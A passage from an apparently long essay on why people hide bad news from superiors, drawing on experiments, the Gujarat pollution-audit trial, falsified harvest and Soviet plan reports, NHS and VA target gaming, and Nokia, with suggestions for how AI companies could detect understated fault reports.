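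The experiment that comes closest to testing a punitive target appears in a dissertation, Park (2007), *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, and again in Park, Im and Keil (2008), *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*. Students imagined finding major defects in one of a product's two core modules. In half of the versions, an outside supplier had built the module and was contractually responsible for any delay. In the other half, the module was the student's own responsibility. Delivery was either one month or twelve months away. Every version included a warning that a person found responsible for a delay could lose their job.

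Students were more willing to tell the boss when they could blame the supplier. Park estimated this effect with path coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one factor moves when another rises by one standard deviation. The direct effect on willingness was 0.16. There was also an indirect effect, because being able to blame the supplier made students feel more strongly that the boss ought to know (0.35), which increased their sense of personal duty (0.61), which made them more willing to report (0.49). Multiplying the three gives about 0.10, so the total effect is about 0.26. Urgency had only an indirect effect, which comes to about 0.12 by the same calculation.

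The effects are modest, and the average student was fairly willing to report anyway, at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The result is mildly encouraging for a hospital or bank that buys its AI tools, because staff there can usually blame the supplier for a fault, though this helps less if their own manager chose the tool. Park and colleagues also suggest that managers could get more reports by stressing how little time is left to fix defects. This advice seems risky, since people are also more likely to miss a tighter deadline.

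The students had 2.6 years of work experience on average. Park dropped 33 of the original 192 for not completing the questionnaire or failing checks that they had taken in the scenario. Inexperience may not matter much. *Will they report it?* (2012) gave part of Keil's test to graduates, 70% of whom had worked, and found no significant difference between those with and without work experience. A bigger problem is that participants were only predicting what they would do.

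### The same question with real money

Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, ran a role-play and two laboratory experiments with real pay, which gave different results. In their set-up, a manager with two workers chooses between an ambitious project and a safe one. The ambitious project always fails if either worker has made a mistake. If a worker admits a mistake, the manager can switch to the safe project, which then pays all three more. Afterwards the manager can deduct money from either worker.

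The researchers expected managers to blame workers more when the ambitious project had promised higher earnings, and workers to hide more mistakes as a result. Blame rose with the lost earnings in the role-play, but with real workers and real money, larger losses led to neither more punishment nor more concealment. The software experiments used only role-play, so their results may not carry over to real behaviour either.

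Even so, workers hid 34% of their mistakes in the first laboratory experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, managers also took more money from a worker who reported a mistake than from one who hid it, which is the "honesty penalty" of the title. Since a report helps the whole team but costs only the person who makes it, each worker does best if the other one reports. Managers tended to reward whole teams for honesty, but that doesn't help the individual who has to report. Keeping managers with the same team for several rounds, which might have taught them not to punish honesty, made no difference.

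The deductions were too small to explain the silence by themselves, and Sloof and colleagues suspect that workers also cared about their image.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test professional auditors.

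Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed technical degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

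But a plant that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the next year, so auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

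To check the reports, the researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat the measurements. The legal limit for suspended dust, one of the pollutants, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the old system were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, perhaps because reporting a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

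The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors got a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
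- The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- From the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

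False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. But some lying continued. Auditors reported dust levels just under the limit at 39% of the plants, while the back-checks found such levels at 14%.

Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once. They reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. So the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. It also can't have come simply from auditors earning more, since the extra income would have helped them do better work at both kinds of plant.

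The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely moved, because the worst polluters made the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

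The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

The regulator got these honest reports while keeping the same penalties for pollution. The difference was that auditors no longer lost business by reporting violations. This suggests that an organisation can keep penalising a fault and still learn about it, provided that the person who reports it is not the one penalised. That is harder to arrange inside a company, where the engineer who finds a problem often works for the manager who is held responsible for it.

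### Which of the four changes mattered

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test the changes separately.

The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could skip the work and either keep the higher fee or give the plant part of it for allowing this. Without random assignment, plants would still want to hire lenient auditors, even with back-checks in place. At the old fee, randomly assigned auditors would have had too little money to take the measurements. In the concealment inequality, random assignment and central pay reduced what an auditor lost by being honest, back-checks raised the chance of discovery, and the bonus increased what an auditor lost by being inaccurate. If each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of being back-checked, an auditor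 who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

The bonus began a year after the rest of the new system, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing comparable happened at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus, so attributing the jump to it assumes that nothing else changed for those auditors at the same time.

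The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also began checking plants in the old system, which the auditors there had not expected. Auditors who had recently had such a check then reported more accurately at those plants. There is no similar evidence on random assignment or central pay.

It is also unclear whether the effect would last. Two years is a short time, and Duflo and colleagues concede that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. They put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The problem they addressed is not confined to Gujarat, since the audited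 party hired its own auditor in every audit market they knew of.

### From two dollars to a career

None of these experiments put an employee's career at risk, and none involved AI. Schweitzer's students could earn at most $14, and Park's students could lose only an imaginary job. The Gujarat auditors had real income at stake, but they were outside contractors reporting on other companies' factories.

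The inequality only partly supports the idea that people who lie for $2 would lie far more often to save a career, because it depends on the ratio of the two penalties and not on their size. Larger stakes matter once people's dislike of lying is included. Suppose the penalty for a miss is 10, lying adds 20, the chance of discovery is 20%, and the discomfort of lying is equivalent to a penalty of 5. Concealment then carries an average penalty of 6 + 5 = 11, so the person admits the miss. If both penalties are a hundred times larger and the discomfort stays the same, the average penalty is 605 for concealment and 1,000 for honesty, so someone who was honest in the laboratory may lie at work.

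With a 50% chance of discovery, though, honesty is the better choice at either scale, and its advantage grows with the stakes. Many workplaces may be closer to this case than the experiments were. Schweitzer's students had good reason to think nobody could catch them, while an engineer's colleagues have often seen the same logs. Schweitzer and colleagues say that goals may not increase lying much where other people can see the results.

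The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often staff at an AI company hide problems, and could be too high or too low. The experiments are better evidence about causes, because the researchers changed one thing, or one package of things, and kept the rest the same. Researchers can't ethically threaten a random half of a company's engineers with dismissal, so evidence about that kind of fear has to come from real organisations, where pressure, heavy workloads and bad management usually occur together and their effects are hard to separate.

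## Traces of false reporting in official statistics

Governments have set targets for officials whose careers, and sometimes lives, depended on meeting them. These cases were not experiments, so researchers have to work out from the records what people did to the figures. They mainly use three methods.

### Bunching, second measurements and instruments

A common sign of false reporting is too many figures that just meet a threshold. Suppose a ministry expects each local office to process 100 applications a month, and managers lose a bonus if their office misses the target. Output varies, so roughly as many offices should process 98 or 99 applications as 100 or 101. If 20 offices report 98 or 99 and 80 report 100 or 101, instead of about 50 each, then about 30 offices that would have fallen just short reported meeting the target, whether through false reporting or some other means.

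Some offices that report figures just above a target may have reached it honestly, by keeping staff late on the last day of the month. Extra effort and false figures leave the same pattern, so bunching is only a reason to look more closely. Checking for bunching also misses big lies. An office that processed 60 applications and reports 130 doesn't appear in the group just below the target or the group just above it.

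Researchers can also compare reports with an independent measurement, as the engineering colleges did for the pollution audits in Gujarat. This can catch lies of any size and show how large they are, provided that the second measurement doesn't depend on the same people. Honest measurements can also differ, so a small gap is weak evidence of lying. Under a government that controls the press and the statisticians, an independent figure may not appear for decades.

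The last method is to compare readings from before and after an instrument replaces a person. If an official writes down pollution readings until 31 March and a machine transmits them from 1 April, a sudden jump on that date is suspicious, because the air rarely changes overnight. But the new instrument may be more sensitive or stand on a dirtier street.

These methods need many comparable records. An AI company releases too few models each year to find bunching in their risk ratings, but it could look for bunching in thousands of internal fault reports, for example by checking whether severity scores pile up just below the level that would delay a launch.

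### The harvest of 1958

The most disastrous known case of false reporting is probably China's Great Leap Forward (1958–1961). According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, Mao Zedong wanted to outproduce Great Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union. The state had taken over farming and moved millions of peasants into industry. Production teams, which were groups of farming households, reported grain figures to the commune, and the figures then passed through the county and the province to the central government. Grain quotas came down through the same levels.

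The centre had almost no other way to learn about the harvest, as Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) explain in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*. The state had closed the private grain markets, so a shortage could not show up in rising prices. Newspapers printed the official successes, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices, and its local counterparts answered to local party leaders. The bureau's director, Xue Muqiao, wrote in his memoirs that he advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased the local leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case the centre asked for them later.

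In June 1958 a commune in Henan announced a record wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places soon claimed even more, and people called the new records "sputniks". By September, Guangdong was claiming 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 45 kilograms per square metre. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later figures for the real harvest. Some of these figures appear here in millions of tonnes.

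| Province | Reported | Real | Reported as a multiple of real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 2.0 |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| All 22 provinces | 417 | 186 | 2.2 |

All 22 provinces exaggerated their harvests. Anhui, Hebei, Hubei and Jiangsu each reported exactly 22.5 million tonnes, although their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million. The reported figure equals 45 billion jin, a round number that looks chosen rather than measured.

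Leaders knew that officials were exaggerating, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao a national estimate of 425 million tonnes, which already allowed for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million. In the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", subordinates tell a superior what the superior already believes, but a rational superior corrects for this, so the resulting decisions aren't systematically biased. Fan and colleagues think Mao corrected far too little because he wanted the figures to be true.

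### Real grain for imaginary harvests

The central government acted on these numbers. Worried about what to do with so much grain, Mao proposed sowing less of it, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the one before, but the state collected at least 10% more grain from the countryside. It also exported 4.2 million tonnes, twice as much as in 1957. Those exports would have fed about 22 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day, enough for an average villager to do heavy work.

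Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961, on top of the deaths in a normal year. Their total is near the bottom of the published range of 16.5 to 45 million.

People who doubted the figures had reason to keep quiet. In 1958 Mao forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, to confess to excessive caution. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan, lost his post for being too cautious, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo. At a party conference in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap and the false harvest reports in a long letter to Mao. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting large harvests and hiding deaths. The purge may help explain why so few officials corrected their figures once people were starving, though it came too late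 to explain the inflated harvest of 1958.

In 1959 the centre did receive a few reports of grain shortages, but it told the officials who had sent them to find a solution themselves. Several months later the same officials reported that the problem was under control, although the famine in their areas had got worse. Once the centre had made them responsible for solving the shortages, they had a reason to hide any that continued, because these would count as their own failure.

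In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders tried to stop refugees from leaving. Mao heard about this on 24 October 1960. He sent colleagues to the regions and asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. This was a crude way to check official reports while bypassing every layer of the hierarchy. His deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961, and the government then reversed most of its policies.

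### Did the centre know?

Fan and colleagues infer what Mao and the provincial secretaries knew in 1959 from what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. The central government decided how much grain left a province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to hungry villages. The table shows how both amounts changed for each tonne a province's harvest fell below its 1955–1957 average.

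| Year | Grain leaving the province (tonnes) | Grain sold back to villages (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 | 0.28 less | 0.22 more |
| 1956 | 0.29 less | 0.26 more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 0.15 more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 0.11 more |
| 1961 | 0.12 less | 0.05 more |

When floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, China's central government took less grain from the provinces that had suffered most. It didn't do this in 1959 and 1960, when provincial officials were already sending extra grain to the villages, often from state granaries and without telling Beijing. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine roughly two years before the central government did.

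This inference is ingenious, but in 1958 the government also began to fix each province's net contribution of grain based on 1957 levels, so transfers would have stayed much the same whatever the centre knew, unless it made an exception. The argument also assumes that Mao would have helped if he had known. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the party's power rested on the peasants, that Mao knew famines had brought down dynasties, and that he did change course in the end. But Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, uses documents from Chinese state archives to argue that the Great Leap's failure in farming was quickly evident and that the authorities deliberately ignored it. If so, more honest reports might have saved fewer people than Fan and colleagues suggest.

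### Quotas that could not bend

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) offers another explanation, which requires hardly any lying. It starts from the puzzle that people starved even though the countryside as a whole had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villagers still had an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 that Meng and colleagues think would have prevented mass death. So the food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years.

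They explain this with an invented example. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. Region A harvests 250 tonnes in a normal year and region B 170, but in one year out of five both harvests are 20% smaller. The government wants everyone to eat equally well on average, so it takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year, whatever the harvest. In a normal year A keeps 144 tonnes and B 141. In a bad year A harvests 200 and keeps 94, while B harvests 136 and keeps 107. People starve in A, the region with the better land, although the country has grown 336 tonnes and needs only 300.

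Because officials had falsified the harvest reports, Meng and colleagues estimated the real harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the death figures against the 1990 census by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in each county. Local officials in 1959 had no chance to adjust either of these second measurements. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. The remaining 57 to 68% covers all other causes, including bad farming policy, so it can't be used as an estimate of the deaths caused by false reporting.

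Meng and colleagues call inflexible quotas and exaggerated reports complementary explanations, because exaggeration raises the harvest that the government expects. The two accounts disagree mainly about how the quotas worked. Meng and colleagues write that the state based them on verified harvests from two or more years earlier, in which case the sputnik harvest claims of 1958 would have affected the 1959 quotas only a little. Fan and colleagues write that from 1958 the state based quotas on the estimated harvest for the coming year, so a false report led directly to a higher quota.

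Fan and colleagues also deny that the system was inherently rigid. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, the state took less from provinces whose harvests had fallen. After the 1954 flood, for example, it cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes. Meng and colleagues reply, in effect, that the relief in 1954 was not proportional to the losses. But quotas that were slow to adjust don't seem to explain why China sowed less grain and exported more in 1959. Those decisions make sense only if the leaders believed there was a surplus or didn't care about the shortage.

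Rigid quotas may have been a defence against lying. In the years before the famine, local leaders had often reported less grain than they had, so that they could keep some for their villages or themselves. A quota that doesn't depend on this year's report gives leaders less reason to falsify it, but it also doesn't fall when they honestly report a bad harvest.

### Did ambitious officials take more grain?

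Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to trace the famine to officials' careers. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked lower and could hope for promotion. They measured how much excess grain each province handed over, and reported that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. If that were right, it would be evidence more of ambition than fear.

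But the result is not safe to use. In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, in a notice also titled *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including inaccurate descriptions of the statistical models and mistakes in compiling the indicators. The authors say the original data are no longer available, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) tested the idea again by comparing full and alternate members who ranked close to the dividing line between the two groups, and again found that rank affected how much grain a province delivered. The editors refer readers who want to judge the errors to that paper and to a critique by Dali Yang and others. The idea remains plausible, but it needs evidence from other researchers.

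### Soviet managers and the 100% mark

Soviet records identify individual people who falsified reports, which harvest statistics can't do. Factories and farms had to fulfil a plan, and a director who fell short by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. *Pripiski* was the Russian word for the fictional goods that managers added to their reports. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied two sets of cases from once-secret archives: summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 investigations between 1943 and 1962 in which the Communist Party's control commission found the accusation true.

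In the archived cases, the missing output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations, although former Soviet officials had told earlier researchers that small lies were common and large ones too dangerous. These are only the cases that somebody caught and the authorities took seriously, so they can't show how many managers lied or how large the typical lie was.

The false claims bunched at the target. In the 16 party cases that record the figure, no manager claimed less than 100% of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9%. Claiming more would have brought a larger bonus, but also a harder plan the next year (the ratchet effect), and it would probably have drawn attention.

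Managers at a tank factory in Cheliabinsk falsely reported meeting their plan two months in a row. On 31 August 1943 the factory reported that it had completed the August plan, which it did not complete until 15 September. At the end of September it was still 44% short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the plan. Moscow then awarded it third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme was discovered.

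Other schemes needed two parties to cooperate. In 1960 the district of Ovruch in Ukraine owed the state potatoes that it didn't have. Its farms "sold" 2,000 tonnes to the state purchasing office for 680,000 roubles and promised to deliver them in spring. In spring, they bought the nonexistent potatoes back at the retail price, for 1.4 million. Both sides had fulfilled their plans on paper, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and people in eastern Ukraine had fewer potatoes to eat.

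The authorities usually let offenders off lightly. In about four out of five of the party investigations, no one faced anything worse than a transfer to another post, and the party considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no link between the size of a fraud and the penalty. An exception was a short crackdown in 1946 and 1947, when courts sent most of those convicted to prison and sentenced four to death. In terms of the concealment inequality, the penalty for missing the plan was certain and substantial, while the extra penalty for lying was usually small. Managers often retaliated against people who exposed their frauds.

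Harrison thinks managers were treated leniently because experienced ones were scarce, their superiors had often known about the fraud and benefited from it, and punishing them might have meant admitting that the plan was impossible. His main example is the province of Riazan. After Nikita Khrushchev decided in 1958 that the country should match American meat consumption by 1965, Riazan's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, promised more meat than the province's farms could supply. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as already made, and bought meat in other provinces to deliver a second time. The scheme collapsed, Larionov shot himself, and the affair became a public scandal in January 1961. Harrison argues that consumers would have been even worse off if Larionov had relied less on false reports and slaughtered more livestock.

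This was possible because much of the reported meat did not exist. China's harvest figures were also false, but the state collected real grain. The harm a false report does depends mostly on what other people do because of it.

Some modern evidence also links performance pay to accounting fraud. In a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey, which Harrison cites, 6.6% of companies that paid senior executives a fixed salary had experienced such fraud in the past year, compared with 15.5% of companies where performance pay made up more than half of senior executives' pay. The companies may have differed in other ways, and they reported only fraud that they had noticed and were willing to admit.

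### Death ceilings, ambulances and air monitors

In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, such as those in traffic and industry, and exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that in every category many provinces reported a number just below the ceiling and few reported one just above it. Safer roads and mines could reduce deaths but would be unlikely to keep them so precisely under a ceiling, whereas officials could do this by leaving the last few deaths of the year out of the count. Fisman and Wang found no sign that provinces also exaggerated deaths to get an easier ceiling the next year.

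England's health service set similar targets in the early 2000s and published star ratings for each hospital and ambulance organisation. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad result. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe many response times just under eight minutes and far fewer just over. Inspectors found that about a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" some times to bring them under the limit, though crews may also have hurried to meet it.

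Some of the gaming involved no false figures. Ambulance services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, so a service could improve its record by choosing which calls counted. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some left them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of meeting the limit. A check of such a hospital's recorded times would have found nothing wrong. Auditors did find false records elsewhere, at nine hospital organisations that had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients.

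The clearest evidence from instruments comes from Chinese cities, where local officials reported air pollution until the government installed monitors that sent readings automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of readings before and after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, officials had been underreporting PM10 by about a quarter. The cities switched on different dates, so a single spell of bad weather can't explain the jump. Differences between the old and new equipment are harder to rule out, but they would not obviously explain why the jump was larger in poorer cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, which suggests that residents had underestimated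 the danger.

Automatic readings work well for dust because everyone agrees on what to measure. An AI company could likewise send raw test results straight to its reviewers, so that team leads couldn't understate them. Somebody would still have to choose the tests, and the English ambulance services improved their figures at the step of choosing what to measure.

### Who changed the number, and why

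Even a very large gap between a report and the truth doesn't show who caused it. The 22 Chinese provinces together reported 2.2 times their real harvest. That would happen if teams, communes, counties and provinces each added 22% to the figure they received. It would also happen if everyone below the province reported honestly and the provincial leaders more than doubled the total. In the first case, a county official might have believed the commune's number and added only a little to it. Random checks of villages would expose the first kind of exaggeration, but the central government could catch the second just by adding up the county reports itself.

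Motives are even harder to recover. Mao punished doubters and promoted enthusiasts in the same year, so frightened officials and ambitious ones had reason to report the same harvest. To separate them, researchers would have to compare officials who had a job to lose but no prospect of promotion with officials who had both, and the records rarely allow it. Even in the Soviet files, which contain names and sometimes many pages of detail, Harrison found mixed motives. Some managers lied to hide theft or incompetence. Others lied to protect their factory or region when they saw no other way to meet a promise, and many of them took little for themselves. A no-fault rule might have persuaded this second group to admit a shortfall, but managers who were stealing would still have had reason to lie.

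## Inquiries into Nokia, the Phoenix veterans' hospital and Boeing

Official statistics can show that somebody changed a figure, but rarely who did it or why. At the phone maker Nokia, a veterans' hospital in Phoenix and the aircraft maker Boeing, researchers or investigators could question the intermediaries and read some of what they had written at the time. All three organisations had already failed publicly, so most of the people questioned had reason to excuse their own conduct.

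### Nokia's phones were always a month or two away

In 2007 Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide. Six years later it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines what went wrong between 2005 and 2010. It draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, including five with Nokia's chief executive from 2006 to 2010.

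Nokia's top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and knew that they had no touch screen to match it. Nokia's operating system, Symbian, was old and hard to improve, and its intended successor, MeeGo, needed years of work. But investors watched sales every quarter, so top managers demanded touch-screen phones by dates that many software managers privately thought impossible.

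The penalty for missing these dates was mostly informal. Middle managers feared losing their standing, their project's funding or their job, and some had to reapply for their posts because of frequent reorganisations. Many had heard stories about the chairman, who had previously been chief executive, shouting at people. One manager remembered him telling a hall full of developers that 15% of them would be gone in a year if nothing changed. Another said that top managers believed whoever promised the most, and cut the responsibilities of those who called a schedule unrealistic.

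Reports to superiors were therefore too optimistic. One middle manager described a supervisor who had the points on a chart moved to make progress look better before presenting it to executives. Others said that people hid usability results and faked progress in demonstrations. One software unit did not report its delay because it expected another unit to admit one first. It could then ask for six extra weeks without taking the blame.

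Top managers came to believe that each phone was nearly finished. One of them said that products were one or two years late, but people always talked about them as one or two months from completion. This did more harm than just hiding the delay, because managers who thought a phone was due in six weeks would not start a thorough software repair that might have taken six months.

Customers eventually found out about the problems. The N97, which Nokia launched in 2009 to beat the iPhone, worked so badly that one top manager called it a "cold shower". The next challenger, the N8, came out a year late. Nokia replaced its chief executive in September 2010 and decided a few months later to use Microsoft's software. Vuori and Huy later studied how other groups in the company helped top managers cope with their emotions as Nokia moved from phones to networks (*Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During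 Strategy Making*, 2022).

### Was fear the reason or the excuse?

Some interviewees described their fear directly. One manager wanted to object to an absurd deadline, felt their heart race at the thought, and said nothing. Another knew that hiding a problem would hurt more later, and compared the delay to putting off the dentist. The concealment inequality describes such people poorly because they aren't weighing the chance of discovery against the penalty.

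But all of these people were looking back on a famous failure. Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021), in *The curse of agility*, argue that it is very hard to establish causes by working backwards from a collapse, and that all research on Nokia is tentative without the company's archives. Nokia's former leaders also blame one another. The old chairman blames his successor in his memoirs, and a later chairman blames the old chairman in his own book. Lamberg and colleagues prefer to explain the failure by decisions that outsiders can trace, such as developing several operating systems at once and organising the company so that those systems competed. Their own study also relies on oral history, so problems of memory could also affect it.

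Fear is also a convenient explanation for both middle and top managers. Middle managers can say they were afraid to report a problem when they actually didn't know how to write the software, and top managers can say they were misled when they had ignored a warning. Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker are more convincing. Several top managers admitted that they didn't understand software and hadn't wanted to believe the bad news, and one confirmed that a person who was too negative risked being replaced.

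Vuori and Huy also looked for evidence from before the collapse. They found a 2007 news article about fear driving Nokia staff to join unions, a consultant's report from the same year about a lack of courage, and a former employee's book, written in 2008, that described an "atmosphere of fear". Two employees described fear among their colleagues in private notes from 2005 to 2007, and one also described their own. Office emails contained little evidence of fear, but several people said they had suspected the company of reading their email.

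The researchers' check with other staff offers only limited reassurance. They sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of those agreed. The other 294 may have agreed too, or they may not have taken the time to respond.

Some of the hopeful reports were probably sincere. Many middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the fast mobile network of the time. But there is good evidence that Nokia's middle managers were afraid, and their fear very likely made some reports false. It is much less certain that more honest reports would have saved the company, since Nokia would still have had to write the software.

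### Fourteen days in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In 2011 its senior officials set a 14-day goal for new appointments and based bonuses on it, according to Associated Press' *US audit* (2014). The Phoenix director, Sharon Helman, added a campaign called the "Wildly Important Goal", and posters showed which clinics were meeting the goal.

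A patient's official waiting time depended on when a clerk started the clock. For existing patients it started on the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come in. For new patients it started only when a clerk made an appointment or put the patient on an electronic waiting list. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes several ways in which this went wrong:

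- Clerks looked for a free slot, offered it to the patient, and entered that day as the desired date, which made the wait zero days. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they took the date from the free slots instead of asking the patient.
- Clerks received a daily list of appointments that were more than 14 days after the desired date. Eleven of 34 staff said that they "fixed" these or had instructions to. They could rebook the same patient into the same slot with a later desired date.
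- Of 55 staff, 28 said they had printed or received patients' details on paper instead of putting them into the system. Some printouts lay in desks for weeks, and the clock had not yet started.

Clerks destroyed the printouts once the names were on the electronic list, so nobody could later work out how long those patients had waited. For other patients, the inspectors searched samples of appointments for the first sign that the patient had wanted care.

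| Measure | Helman's claim | Inspectors' estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

Even these estimates left out patients who were still waiting. In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official list for a primary care appointment, and the inspectors found more than 3,500 others who were not on it. In their interim report in May, they had put the number missing from the list at about 1,700 (The Washington Times, 2014).

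The hospital also tracked how many days ahead the third free appointment was, because a cancellation might have opened up the first or second. For new patients, this fell from 231 days to about 12 in less than a year. Part of the drop came from moving people with distant appointments to earlier ones, which presumably helped them. But clerks had also begun to put new patients on the waiting list or hold their requests instead of booking them. When the figure was lowest, about 1,200 veterans were on the list without an appointment, but anyone back-checking the free appointments would have found nothing wrong.

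The inspectors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths.

### The warnings that reached the director

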